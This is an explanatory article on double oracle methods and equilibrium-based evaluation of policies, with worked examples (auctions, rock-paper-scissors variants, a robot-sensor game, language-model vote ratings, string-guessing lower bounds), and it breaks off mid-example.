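# Double oracle methods for evaluating games with very many joint strategies: what they guarantee about precision and early stopping

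## Why does evaluating a group of policies take so many games?

Double oracle methods solve games that have too many strategies to examine one by one. They start with a few strategies for each player, solve that small game, add each player's best reply to the solution, and repeat until they pass a stopping test. Machine-learning researchers use them to study groups of learned policies. A policy is a rule, now usually a neural network, that picks an agent's next action from what the agent has observed. The performance of a driving or poker policy depends on the other policies around it, so a full evaluation covers every combination of policies that could meet. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents.

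### Players, payoffs and equilibria

In game theory, a game has players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff for each player that depends on what everyone chose. A joint strategy is one choice of strategy for every player, and the payoff table lists each player's expected payoff for every joint strategy. In a zero-sum game, the payoffs in each joint strategy add up to zero, so with two players one side's gain is the other's loss, as in chess. All other games are general-sum, such as cars merging onto a highway, where a crash harms all of them.

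Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, work through a small general-sum game in which three bidders compete for three goods. An auctioneer sells the goods one after another, each to the highest bidder at the price bid. A bidder's strategy is to bid a fixed fraction (0.3, 0.5 or 0.7) of the value the next good would add to the goods already won. On average over 10,000 simulated runs, each bidder earns 51.5 when all three use 0.3. A bidder who alone switches to 0.5 earns 44.2, and one who switches to 0.7 earns 28.9. No other strategy earns more against two opponents who use 0.3, so 0.3 is a best response to them. This holds for all three bidders, so the joint strategy is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone.

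Exploitability measures how far a joint strategy falls short of that condition. It is the sum, over all players, of what each could gain by switching to a best response while the others keep their strategies, and it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. Some papers call it NashConv. When all three bidders use 0.7, each earns 22.0 and could earn 29.9 by dropping to 0.5, so the exploitability is 3 × 7.9 = 23.7. When all three use 0.5, each earns 36.8 and could earn 36.9 by switching to 0.3, so the exploitability is only 0.3. Yet the bidders earn far less there than the 51.5 of the equilibrium. Low exploitability means that no player can gain much by switching, but the payoffs can still be far from those of an exact equilibrium.

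Players may also randomise. Rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium in fixed choices, but it has one in which both players choose each option a third of the time. John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. In two-player zero-sum games, a computer can find an equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for general-sum games, and complexity theorists doubt that one exists. A general-sum game can also have several equilibria with different payoffs. For example, if two friends want to attend the same concert, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky, going together to either concert is an equilibrium, and the definition of equilibrium doesn't favour one over the other.

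### Trained policies as strategies

In chess or poker, a strategy is strictly speaking a complete plan for every position that could arise, and there are too many of these plans to list. Researchers instead treat each trained policy as a single strategy and study the game of choosing which policy to play, which they call a meta-game or empirical game. Muller, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning*, illustrate the difference with poker, where "fold" is an action in the game itself and "play defensively" is a strategy in the meta-game. In a meta-game for Go, the strategies might be different versions of DeepMind's program AlphaGo, and the payoffs their win rates against one another.

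The payoffs of a meta-game have to be estimated by playing the games and averaging the results. Koliou and Vouros (2025), in *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics*, studied a task in which two agents colour the blocks of a grid so that neighbouring blocks differ. They trained 11 policies with distinct styles, such as a preference for warm colours or for difficult blocks, and simulated 5,000 games for each pair of styles. With 11 styles for each player, there are 121 pairs, which takes 605,000 games if every pair is run separately. The resulting payoffs are still estimates, and they cover only those 11 policies, so another policy could be better than all of them.

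### Counting the joint strategies

If each of N players has k strategies, there are k^N joint strategies. *α^α-Rank* (Yang, Tutunov and colleagues, 2019) reports experiments at two very different sizes: five simulated cars on a highway with five driving policies each, and a physics model of 25 magnetic spins, where each spin is a player with two strategies, up and down. The table below adds a middle case of five players with 30 policies each. Thirty is a modest number of policies if a training run saves snapshots periodically.

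| Players (N) | Strategies each (k) | Joint strategies (k^N) | Numbers in the payoff table (N × k^N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3,125 | 15,625 |
| 5 | 30 | 24,300,000 | 121,500,000 |
| 25 | 2 | 33,554,432 | 838,860,800 |

Going from 5 to 30 policies multiplies the first count by 6^5, or 7,776. In the 25-player game, each additional player doubles the size of the table, despite having only two strategies.

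Symmetry can reduce these numbers. If all players have the same strategies and payoffs, and only the number of players using each strategy matters, the experimenter needs one entry for each way of dividing the players among the strategies. The three-bidder auction has 27 joint strategies but only 10 distinct ones. Under full symmetry, five players with 30 policies would need 278,256 entries instead of 24.3 million, and 25 players with two strategies would need 26. This reduction fails when players have different roles, such as a goalkeeper and a striker, and Wellman and colleagues point out that even the symmetric count grows exponentially in whichever is smaller, the number of players or the number of strategies.

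### Why one rating per policy is not enough

It would be much cheaper to give each policy one number and compare the numbers. Arpad Elo's rating system, which he designed for chess, does this. If players i and j have ratings r_i and r_j, the formula puts the probability that i beats j at

1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400)).

Each game shifts both ratings slightly, bringing the predicted result closer to the observed one. The formula uses only the difference between the ratings, so if A is rated above B and B above C, it must also predict an advantage for A over C.

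Ratings fail when strategies beat one another in a cycle. Suppose one player always plays rock, another always paper and a third always scissors. Each wins one pairing and loses one, so all three get the same rating, and the formula gives every match even odds although paper beats rock every time. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) state in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that ratings can reproduce a set of win rates if and only if, for every three players i, j and k, the log-odds of i beating j, j beating k and k beating i add up to zero. In a cycle all three log-odds are positive, so no ratings can fit.

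Such cycles also occur among strong programs. In match data that Balduzzi and colleagues analysed, an AlphaGo version built on a value network (which estimates who is winning) beat a version built on a policy network (which proposes moves) 70% of the time. The policy-network version beat another program, Zen, every time, and Zen beat the value-network version 60% of the time. Elo ratings fitted to eight Go programs gave the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) lists further cycles in the video games Age of Empires II, StarCraft II and Dota 2.

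Elo ratings can also go wrong without any cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives win rates of 55% for A against B, 52% for B against C and 90% for A against C. These rates rank A above B and B above C, but Elo ratings that reproduce the first two put A's chance against C at about 57%. Adding many near-duplicates of an opponent that A beats also raises A's rating, although A has not changed. The Elo formula covers only two-sided contests, so it doesn't apply when five cars share a road and there is no probability that one "beats" another.

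### α-Rank

α-Rank, which Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, introduced, drops the idea of one rating per policy and ranks whole joint strategies. It works for any number of players and for general-sum games, and it uses the response graph. Each node of this graph is a joint strategy. An arrow runs from one node to another if a single player, by changing strategy while the others stay put, moves between them and gets a higher payoff. α-Rank sends a random walk through the graph and ranks the nodes by the share of time the walk spends at each.

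The rule for the walk comes from a model of evolution. Imagine a population of m individuals for each player, with everyone in a population using the same strategy. Occasionally one individual switches at random to another strategy. Members of that population then copy one another, and they are more likely to copy whoever earns more; the parameter α sets how strongly payoffs sway them. Let Δ be the newcomer's payoff minus the payoff of the old strategy. Whenever the number of newcomers changes, the odds that it falls rather than rises are e^(−αΔ). The probability ρ that a single newcomer eventually takes over the population is therefore

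ρ = 1 / (1 + e^(−αΔ) + e^(−2αΔ) + … + e^(−(m−1)αΔ)) = (1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−mαΔ)),

or simply 1/m if Δ is zero. With m = 50 and α = 1, a newcomer that earns 1 more takes over with probability 0.63. One that earns 1 less has practically no chance.

At each step of the walk, there are N(k − 1) ways for exactly one player to change strategy. The walk picks one of them with equal probability, makes the change with probability ρ, and otherwise stays where it is. The probability of moving from joint strategy s to a neighbour σ is therefore ρ / (N(k − 1)), where the Δ in ρ is computed from the payoffs of the player who changes.

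At any finite α, the walk can get from every node to every other, because even bad changes have a tiny chance. It therefore has a single stationary distribution, meaning that the long-run share of time it spends at each node doesn't depend on where it starts. As α grows, steps against the arrows become extremely rare and the walk settles into the sink components, which are groups of nodes that can all reach one another and that no arrow leaves. Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend raising α until the ranking stops changing. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2019) also describes a version with α set to infinity and a small chance of a backward step, which keeps the graph connected.

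Rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes shows what α does. Rock beats scissors for a payoff of 1, paper beats rock for 0.5, and scissors beat paper for 0.1, and the loser loses the same amount. The game is symmetric and has two players, so α-Rank can use a single population, whose nodes are rock, paper and scissors. A paper newcomer among rock players earns 0.5 while they earn −0.5 against it, so the payoff difference Δ is 1. For scissors entering paper Δ is 0.2, and for rock entering scissors it is 2. With m = 50 and α = 1, the takeover probabilities are 0.63, 0.18 and 0.86. Takeovers in the opposite direction have a probability of at most about one in 100,000.

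The walk therefore circles from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. The time it spends at each node is proportional to one divided by the probability of leaving that node, which gives 1.58 for rock, 5.52 for paper and 1.16 for scissors. Dividing each of these by their total gives the row for α = 1 below, and the same calculation gives the other rows.

| α | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
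| near 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 19.2% | 66.8% | 14.0% |
| 10 | 31.7% | 36.6% | 31.7% |
| 100 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Near α = 0, payoffs have no influence. At intermediate α, the size of the payoffs matters, and paper ranks highest because scissors gains little by displacing it. At large α, a switch to a strategy that beats the current one almost certainly succeeds, so only who beats whom matters, and the three strategies tie. The Nash equilibrium of the same game plays rock 1/16 of the time, paper 5/8 and scissors 5/16.

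Omidshafiei and colleagues report the same contrast for their own biased version of the game. They regard the tie as the right answer to a descriptive question, because each strategy can displace another and be displaced in turn, so none outlasts the rest. The equilibrium would be more useful to someone choosing what to play against a clever opponent. At large α, a win by 0.1 counts as much as a win by 1, and whether that is acceptable depends on what the ranking is for.

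If we add a fourth strategy that narrowly beats the other three, arrows run from all three to it and none lead back. It is then a sink component by itself and, at large enough α, has nearly all of the mass in the stationary distribution. A game can also have several sink components. In the version of the concert game that Omidshafiei and colleagues analyse, the outcome where both players go to the opera and the outcome where both go to the movies are separate sinks, each with half the mass.

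### Playing, storing and solving

α-Rank needs the payoff for every joint strategy, and its cost has three parts that are easy to run together. Playing the matches comes before any ranking. Each entry of the table takes many games, because outcomes are noisy. If 100 games per entry were enough for the 25-player case, and each game took one second, filling the table would take a single machine about 106 years.

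Storage is a separate problem. The random walk has k^N nodes, so a full matrix of its step probabilities would have k^N rows and k^N columns. Nearly all the entries are zero because only one player changes strategy at a time, which leaves N(k − 1) + 1 non-zero entries in each row. That is still about 872 million non-zero entries for 25 players with two strategies each, and about 3.5 billion for five players with 30 each.

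The last step is to solve for the stationary distribution. Omidshafiei and colleagues show that this takes time at most cubic in the number of joint strategies, so they call the method tractable. Yang and colleagues object that the number of joint strategies is exponential in the number of players, so the running time is exponential if the input is the list of N × k policies that an experimenter starts with. Both statements are correct, but they use different definitions of the input. The objection is more relevant to someone who has a group of trained policies and no table yet. Yang and colleagues also express the costs in dollars.

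Better numerical methods can reduce the memory and computation needed to store the payoff table and solve the game, but they don't reduce the number of matches unless they also leave entries of the table unplayed. Leaving entries out looks promising because an experimenter can check whether a given joint strategy without randomisation is a Nash equilibrium using only its own payoffs and those of its N(k − 1) neighbours in the response graph. For 25 players with two strategies each, that is 26 entries out of 33.5 million.

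## How does double oracle solve a large game from a small part of it, and when may it stop?

Checking whether a joint strategy is an equilibrium takes few entries of the payoff table, but it requires a candidate. Double oracle finds one in two-player zero-sum games. Each round also gives a lower and an upper bound on the value of the full game, and the gap between them limits how much the players could still gain by switching strategies.

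### Origins in robot planning

McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, devised the double oracle method for a robot that must cross a building where an adversary has placed sensors to watch it. The robot cannot detect the sensors, so it must choose its route without knowing where they are. A route's cost is its length plus a penalty for each cell that a sensor covers. The robot wants a low cost and the adversary a high one, so this is a two-player zero-sum game in which the robot's strategies are routes and the adversary's are sensor placements. Even a coarse map has far too many routes to list.

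If we know the probability of each placement, however, we can calculate the expected cost of every cell, and a shortest-path algorithm can find the route with the lowest expected cost without trying every route. Such a procedure is called an oracle because it takes a fixed, possibly randomised, strategy of the opponent and returns a best response.

McMahan and colleagues first used this oracle in a version of Benders' decomposition, a technique for large linear programs that Jacques Benders published in 1962. A linear program maximises or minimises a linear function under linear constraints, and standard software can solve it. McMahan explains the idea geometrically in his doctoral thesis, *Robust Planning in Domains with Stochastic Outcomes, Adversaries, and Partial Observability* (2006). The adversary chooses placement probabilities q, and the robot responds with the route that has the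 lowest expected cost. Each route's expected cost is a linear function of q, so the robot's lowest cost is the minimum of many linear functions, one per route. The adversary wants the q that maximises this minimum.

With only a few routes on the list, the minimum is either exact or too high. The algorithm finds the best q for the short list, then uses the oracle to find the cheapest route at that q. Adding this route to the list corrects any error there. The algorithm stops when the oracle returns a route already on the list.

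This "single oracle" algorithm still keeps every sensor placement in memory. With two sensors and 100 possible locations, there are 4,950 placements, and each needs its own list of costs for the whole map. To avoid this, double oracle gives the adversary an oracle and a short list of placements too.

### The algorithm

The game has two players, Row and Column. When Row plays x and Column plays y, Row's payoff is u(x, y) and Column's is −u(x, y). When they randomise with probabilities p and q, Row's average payoff is u(p, q). The value v of the game is the highest average payoff that Row can guarantee whatever Column does. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, it is also the lowest average payoff to which Column can hold Row.

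Each player starts with at least one strategy in a restricted set. A round then has four steps:

1. Solve the restricted game by linear programming. This gives equilibrium strategies p and q and a value w.
2. Use Row's oracle to find a best response to q among all of Row's strategies, inside or outside the restricted set. Let U be the payoff it earns.
3. Use Column's oracle to find a best response to p among all of Column's strategies. Let L be the payoff it leaves for Row.
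4. Stop if U − L is no larger than a chosen tolerance ε. Otherwise add both best responses to the restricted sets and begin the next round.

### Why the bounds hold

U is an upper bound on v because Column can play q, and then no strategy of Row's earns more than U. L is a lower bound because Row can play p, and then earns at least L against everything. The restricted value w lies between the same bounds. It is the most that Row can earn against q with strategies from the restricted set, so opening up the remaining strategies can only raise it, which gives w ≤ U. The same argument for Column gives L ≤ w. Every round therefore establishes

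L ≤ v ≤ U and L ≤ w ≤ U.

The gap U − L is exactly the exploitability of (p, q) in the full game. It is the sum of U − w, what Row could gain by switching from p to a best response, and w − L, what Column could gain by switching from q to a best response.

Suppose both oracles return strategies already in the restricted sets, so neither player adds one. Since (p, q) is an equilibrium of the restricted game, no strategy in Row's restricted set earns more than w against q. Row's best response to q is in that set, so U = w. Similarly, L = w. The gap is then zero, so (p, q) is an equilibrium of the full game and v = w.

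The restricted set can grow even when the gap is already zero, because an oracle may return a new strategy that ties with the old ones. The gap test avoids this extra round.

The search must end in a finite game, because a positive gap means that at least one player has a better reply than anything in the restricted set, so every round that does not end the search adds a strategy. If Row has m strategies and Column has n, and each starts with one, the algorithm stops after at most m + n − 1 rounds. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Policy Space Response Oracles*, a survey of the methods that grew out of double oracle, that the restricted game may include every strategy by then. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) shows that the number of rounds can also grow exponentially with the size of the game's description.

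The proof requires exact oracles. If an oracle overlooks a better reply, U is too low or L is too high, and the gap looks smaller than it is.

### An example by hand

This example adds two strategies, A and B, to rock-paper-scissors. Both lose to rock, paper and scissors and draw with each other. A win pays 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Each player has five strategies, so the table has 25 entries. Both players start with rock alone, and each player's oracle scans all five strategies.

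In round one, Row's scan against rock gives 0 for rock, 1 for paper, and −1 for each of scissors, A and B. Paper is the best response, so U = 1. By symmetry, Column's scan gives L = −1. The two scans read nine entries in all, because rock's row and rock's column share one.

| Round | Restricted set of each player | Equilibrium of the restricted game | L | U | New strategy | Entries read so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
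| 1 | rock | rock | −1 | 1 | paper | 9 |
| 2 | rock, paper | paper | −1 | 1 | scissors | 16 |
| 3 | rock, paper, scissors | one third each | 0 | 0 | none | 21 |

In round two, paper beats rock, so both players play paper, and the best response is scissors. In round three, rock, paper and scissors each earn 0 against the equal mixture of the three, while A and B earn −1. No strategy earns more than 0, so the gap is zero and the search ends.

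The four unread entries, where both players use A or B, could hold any numbers without changing the result. Even if A beat B for a payoff of 1,000, either player could still average at least 0 against each of the five strategies by mixing rock, paper and scissors equally.

### Stopping at a chosen precision

If the gap is at most ε, neither player can gain more than ε by switching, and w is within ε of v. With a payoff of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a gap of 0.02 means the two players' possible gains add up to one percentage point of win probability.

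Some games require a positive tolerance. *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* (Adam, Horčík and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to games with infinitely many strategies and continuous payoffs. In one of its test games, Row picks x and Column picks y, both between −1 and 1, and Row earns 5xy − 2x² − 2xy² − y. In equilibrium, Row plays 0.2, Column plays 1 with probability 0.78 and −1 with probability 0.22, and the value is −0.48. Scanning every strategy is impossible here, but elementary calculus gives the best responses. If both players start from 0, the first four rounds go as follows.

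| Round | Row's set | Column's set | w | L | U | Gap in this round | Gap between the best bounds so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.125 | 1.125 | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 0.75 | 0, 1 | −0.5 | −1.833 | −0.219 | 1.615 | 0.781 |
| 4 | 0, 0.375, 0.75 | −1, 0, 1 | −0.55 | −0.55 | −0.480 | 0.070 | 0.070 |

The restricted value w is above v in round one and below v in round two. It is neither an upper nor a lower bound on v, because both players are missing strategies.

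The gap grows for two rounds, then falls sharply. Adam and colleagues warn that it need not shrink steadily, and round three shows why. Row plays 0.75 with probability 0.44, which is safe against Column's 0 and 1 but loses heavily against −1, which Column has not yet found.

The last column of the table uses the highest L and the lowest U found so far, which remain valid bounds because the value v is the same in every round. McMahan's thesis keeps these bounds and returns the strategies that produced them. Suppose p gave the lower bound L in one round and q gave the upper bound U in another. If they play each other, Row can gain U − u(p, q) and Column can gain u(p, q) − L. These gains add up to U − L, so p and q form an equilibrium to within that distance, even though they come from the restricted equilibria of different rounds. After round three, Row's 0 from round one and Column's even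 mixture of 0 and 1 from round three have an exploitability of 0.781, less than half that of round three's own pair.

With a tolerance of 0.1, the search stops after round four, but with a tolerance of zero it would never stop. This is because each further best response of Row's lies midway between two earlier ones, and repeatedly taking midpoints, starting from 0 and 0.75, never gives exactly 0.2. Adam and colleagues prove that the search ends after finitely many rounds for any positive tolerance.

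A small gap also limits how much probability an exact equilibrium can give to a poor strategy. Suppose that Row's strategy x earns d less than U against q. Any exact equilibrium strategy for Row earns at least v against q, and therefore at least L. If it plays x with probability π, it earns at most U − πd. So π is at most (U − L)/d, the gap divided by d. The same bound holds for the combined probability of all strategies that earn at least d less than U against q. With a gap of 0.02, strategies that earn at least 0.5 less than the best response have a combined probability of at most 4% in any exact equilibrium. If the gap is zero, no exact equilibrium plays a strategy that earns less than U against q.

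### How much of the table the search reads

When the oracles are exhaustive scans, the work lies in reading payoff entries. Suppose both players have n strategies and the search ends with k in each restricted set. The restricted game contains k² entries. Row's oracle must also check each of Row's n − k excluded strategies against Column's k restricted strategies, which takes k(n − k) entries, and Column's oracle needs the same number. The total is k² + 2k(n − k), or n² − (n − k)².

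| Strategies per player (n) | In the final restricted set (k) | Entries read, at most | Share of the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 21 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 59,100 | 5.9% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 190,000 | 19% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 510,000 | 51% |

Only 900 of the 59,100 entries in the 30-strategy case belong to the restricted game. The other 58,200 are for excluded strategies played against the restricted set. An experimenter who relies on scans cannot skip them, because a strategy left out of the scan might beat everything in the restricted set, and the entries already read would not rule that out. The 59,100 figure is an upper limit because a scan can ignore any opposing strategy that has probability zero.

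In a symmetric game, such as a tournament among 1,000 policies, evaluating one pairing fills two entries of the payoff matrix. If both players end with the same 30 policies, the search needs at most 29,535 of the 499,500 pairings. The saving depends on k, the number of policies each player ends with, which the experimenter does not know in advance.

### The 2003 experiments

An oracle that finds best responses without scanning every strategy can save much more. In the robot game, McMahan and colleagues used Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm as the robot's oracle and a plain scan of the sensor placements as the adversary's. They modelled one hall at Carnegie Mellon University at several resolutions and compared double oracle with a commercial solver that was given the whole problem as one linear program. The computer had a 1 GHz processor and 512 megabytes of memory.

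| Grid | Sensor placements | Direct linear program | Double oracle | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 × 45 | 32 | 56.8 s | 1.9 s | 15 |
| 54 × 45 | 328 | 104.2 s | 8.4 s | 47 |
| 94 × 79 | 136 | 2,835.4 s | 10.5 s | 30 |
| 135 × 113 | 32 | 1,266.0 s | 10.2 s | 14 |
| 135 × 113 | 92 | 8,713.0 s | 18.3 s | 30 |
| 269 × 226 | 16 | not tried | 39.8 s | 17 |
| 269 × 226 | 32 | not tried | 41.1 s | 15 |

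The largest ratio, 8,713 seconds against 18.3, is partly due to a shortage of memory, which slowed the direct solver on the three problems where it took longest. On the two smallest problems, double oracle was 30 and 12 times faster than the direct solver. It also beat the single oracle algorithm on all seven problems, most clearly where the adversary had many placements. McMahan's thesis gives the tolerance as 0.005, in a game where each step has a cost of 1 for the robot and a sensor adds at least 10 to the cost of a cell.

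The solutions relied mostly on a few strategies. In an example with 32 placements (four locations and eight directions), the adversary's equilibrium strategy put 99% of its probability on four of them. Finding routes took at least 90% of the running time, so a faster oracle would have helped more than a faster solver for the restricted games.

### Ratings for the excluded strategies

Dijkstra's algorithm returns one best route and no information about the others. An exhaustive scan is slower, but it scores every strategy by its average payoff against the opponent's equilibrium strategy. In the five-strategy game, it gives rock, paper and scissors a score of 0 and A and B a score of −1, even though A and B never entered the restricted set.

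Balduzzi and colleagues proposed using such scores as ratings and called the method Nash averaging. Unlike Elo ratings, these ratings do not change when someone adds copies of a weak strategy. With a hundred copies of A in the game, the equilibrium still mixes rock, paper and scissors, and every old strategy keeps its score. The method also works for agents and tasks, where one player chooses an agent and the other chooses a task on which that agent does badly. In 2018, Balduzzi and colleagues found that human players tied with the best programs on Atari games under this rating.

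*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later applied equilibrium ratings to language models, using votes from LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same prompt. The payoff of one model against another is its win margin, the share of votes it wins minus the share it loses. Social choice theorists call an equilibrium strategy of this game a maximal lottery. On the pooled votes, the lottery put all its weight on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so each model's score was its margin against that model. Certifying such a result takes only the winner's comparisons with every other model, although finding the winner may take more.

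These ratings are well defined only if the equilibrium is unique or someone picks one. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, the maximal lottery is unique for generic margins, but ties can produce several. An example by Khalaf and colleagues shows how much can depend on this. English-speaking voters prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and model 2 to model 3. Spanish-speaking voters prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. Every margin is 0.6. The scores then depend on the share of votes from each group:

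| English share of the votes | Equilibrium | Score of model 1 | Score of model 2 | Score of model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | models 1 and 3 at 49.5% each, model 2 at 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | model 1 alone, an even mix of 1 and 3, or anything between | 0 | from −0.6 to 0 | 0 |
| 51% | model 1 alone | 0 | −0.6 | −0.012 |

At exactly 50%, model 2 either ties with the others or wins only 20% of its comparisons with the equilibrium opponent, depending on which equilibrium the experimenter uses. A double oracle search that starts from model 1 stops in its first round, because no model scores above 0 against model 1, and gives model 2 a score of −0.6. Nash averaging uses the most evenly spread equilibrium, the one with the highest entropy, which gives all three models a score of 0 here. To apply this rule after a double oracle search, an experimenter must add all strategies whose scores in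 the last scan equal the value, then play their remaining matches.

Ratings can also be unstable when the equilibrium is unique. Moving two percentage points of the vote from one group to the other changes model 2's score from 0 to −0.6, although the equilibrium is unique before and after. Khalaf and colleagues therefore choose the lottery that does best under the least favourable weighting of the voter groups. When they grouped LMArena's voters by the language of their prompts, this lottery was spread over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. Its win rates on the votes used for fitting and on held-out votes differed by about 2%, compared with roughly 6% for the ordinary maximal lottery.

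With more than two players, choosing an equilibrium is harder still. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) adds a third player, who picks the prompt and earns more when the prompt separates the two models. The game is not zero-sum, and with 17 models and 500 prompts it has 144,500 joint strategies. Liu and colleagues found 128 equilibria in which players randomise. Their procedure selects one of these and rates each model by what a player would gain by switching to it, which at an equilibrium is zero or less. They then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. It stayed first in the equilibrium ranking with up to 500 extra prompts, but had already dropped sharply in the Elo ranking with 250. Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the judge, and Liu and colleagues caution against reading the results as an objective ranking.

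*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids choosing among Nash equilibria by using coarse correlated equilibria, in which a shared random draw assigns everyone a strategy and no player gains by committing to a fixed strategy before the draw. The method uses linear programming to make the largest gain from switching as small as possible, fixes the gains of the strategies that reach this limit, and repeats the step for the rest. The resulting gains are unique even when several equilibria produce them, and adding copies of a strategy does not change them.

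Both methods start from a complete payoff table. Liu and colleagues describe filling it as resource-intensive and suggest using the equilibrium to prune models and prompts. A double oracle search could do this, but it would lose part of its guarantee in their game. An equilibrium of the restricted game is still an equilibrium of the full game if no player can improve on it with any strategy in the full game. However, it may be any one of many equilibria, and L and U no longer enclose a single value.

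## How many rounds can double oracle need?

Double oracle is guaranteed to end in a finite two-player zero-sum game, but it may add every strategy first. Two players with 1,000 policies each, starting from one policy each, could need 1,999 rounds. *CAP-DO* (2026) uses a learned model to propose the starting strategies, but its guarantee is still only that it adds at most as many strategies as were missing at the start.

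The guarantee is even less informative for games with many moves, because a strategy is a complete plan for every situation a player may face. With 20 situations and three options in each, a player has 3^20 strategies, or about 3.5 billion.

In practice, double oracle usually needs far fewer rounds. Brian Hu Zhang and Tuomas Sandholm report in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* that tens or hundreds of rounds are enough for strong play, even in games with too many positions to list. McMahan and colleagues' robot game took between 14 and 47 rounds. Zhang and Sandholm also prove that the algorithm is not always this fast.

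### Small equilibria and short searches

A search can reach a gap of zero only when the restricted sets contain an equilibrium of the full game. Suppose every equilibrium gives positive probability to at least S of a player's strategies. If that player starts with one strategy and adds one per round, the search cannot finish before round S. An early finish is therefore possible when the game has an equilibrium that uses few strategies.

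Small equilibria often exist because one side has few strategies. If one player in a two-player zero-sum game has n strategies, the other has an optimal mixture that uses at most n of its own, however many it has. With 32 sensor placements, for example, the robot needs to mix at most 32 routes.

In *An Exact Double-Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information*, Bošanský, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2014) measured how searches behave in games with many moves. Their version of double oracle adds sequences, which are ordered lists of one player's own moves. They compared it with a linear program for the whole game. Their test games included a border patrol game, in which an evader tries to cross a graph past two patrol units, and phantom tic-tac-toe, in which players do not see each other's marks.

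| Game | Rounds | Sequences in the final restricted game, by player | Double oracle | Full linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border patrol, 7 turns | 187 | 17% and 0.3% | 82 s | 352 s |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 335 | 0.6% and 0.2% | 21,197 s | out of memory |
| Simplified poker, up to 4 raises | 152 | 1.8% and 1.8% | 235 s | 278 s |

These runs computed a best response for both players in every round. Variants that computed only one best response per round took more rounds, up to 671 in phantom tic-tac-toe, but less time overall.

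The advantage was largest in the border patrol games, whose equilibria use few sequences. The poker equilibria use more, and there the full linear program was often faster until it ran out of memory. But the size of the equilibrium doesn't fully explain which method is faster. Bošanský and colleagues enlarged the poker game by allowing either more raises or more bet sizes. In both series, the share of sequences in the equilibrium fell to about 2.5%. Double oracle overtook the linear program as the number of raises grew, but tended to stay slower as the number of bet sizes grew. The researchers conjecture that long games suit double oracle because one best response can add several useful moves at once.

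### An exact answer that needs every strategy

Zhang and Sandholm construct games that have very short rules but take double oracle very many rounds to solve. In the simplest, a hider and a guesser each write a string of k bits, one bit at a time, with both players writing each bit at the same time. The game ends at the first mismatch, and the hider wins 1. If all k bits match, the guesser wins 1. The rules need only one state per bit, so with k = 10 the game has ten states, while each player has 1,024 strings to choose from.

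In the only equilibrium, both players choose each of the 1,024 strings with equal probability, because the guesser could choose any string the hider favoured and the hider could use any string the guesser neglected. An exact search therefore has to add every string.

Suppose both players start with the same string. In round one, the hider's best response is a new string, and in round two the guesser adds it too. This pattern repeats, so in round 2t − 1 both restricted sets hold the same t strings, and both players mix them equally. The guesser is right with probability 1/t, so the hider's expected payoff is 1 − 2/t. No other guess would do better, so L = 1 − 2/t. The hider could use a string that the guesser never tries, so U = 1 and the gap is 2/t.

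In even rounds, the hider plays only the one string that the guesser lacks. The gap in those rounds is 2 again, but the earlier bounds remain valid. A tolerance of 0.1 therefore ends the search in round 39, and a tolerance of 0.02 ends it in round 199. An exact answer takes 2,047 rounds, the most that the general guarantee allows. With k = 20, an exact answer would take 2,097,151 rounds, but the round counts for the two tolerances would not change.

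This fast approximation depends on how the oracle breaks ties. In round two, the guesser plays only one string, so the hider earns the maximum with any of the other 1,023. The calculation above assumes that the oracle returns the string already in the hider's set. If it returns a new one, the hider stays one string ahead of the guesser and always plays its newest string, and the gap remains 2 through round 1,024. An oracle that chose at random among the tied strings would nearly always return a new one. To avoid this, the search can add a best response only if it earns more than the player's current strategy.

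### One strategy that takes 1,024 rounds to find

Double oracle needs many rounds in guess-the-string because the equilibrium uses many strategies. It is also slow in the bigger-number game, even though each player's equilibrium strategy is a single number, and stopping early doesn't help there.

Both players choose a whole number from 0 to 2^k − 1 (0 to 1,023 when k = 10). If the numbers are equal, both players score 0. Otherwise the player with the bigger number wins 1 point from the other, or 2 points if it is bigger by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose the largest number, since every other number loses to it.

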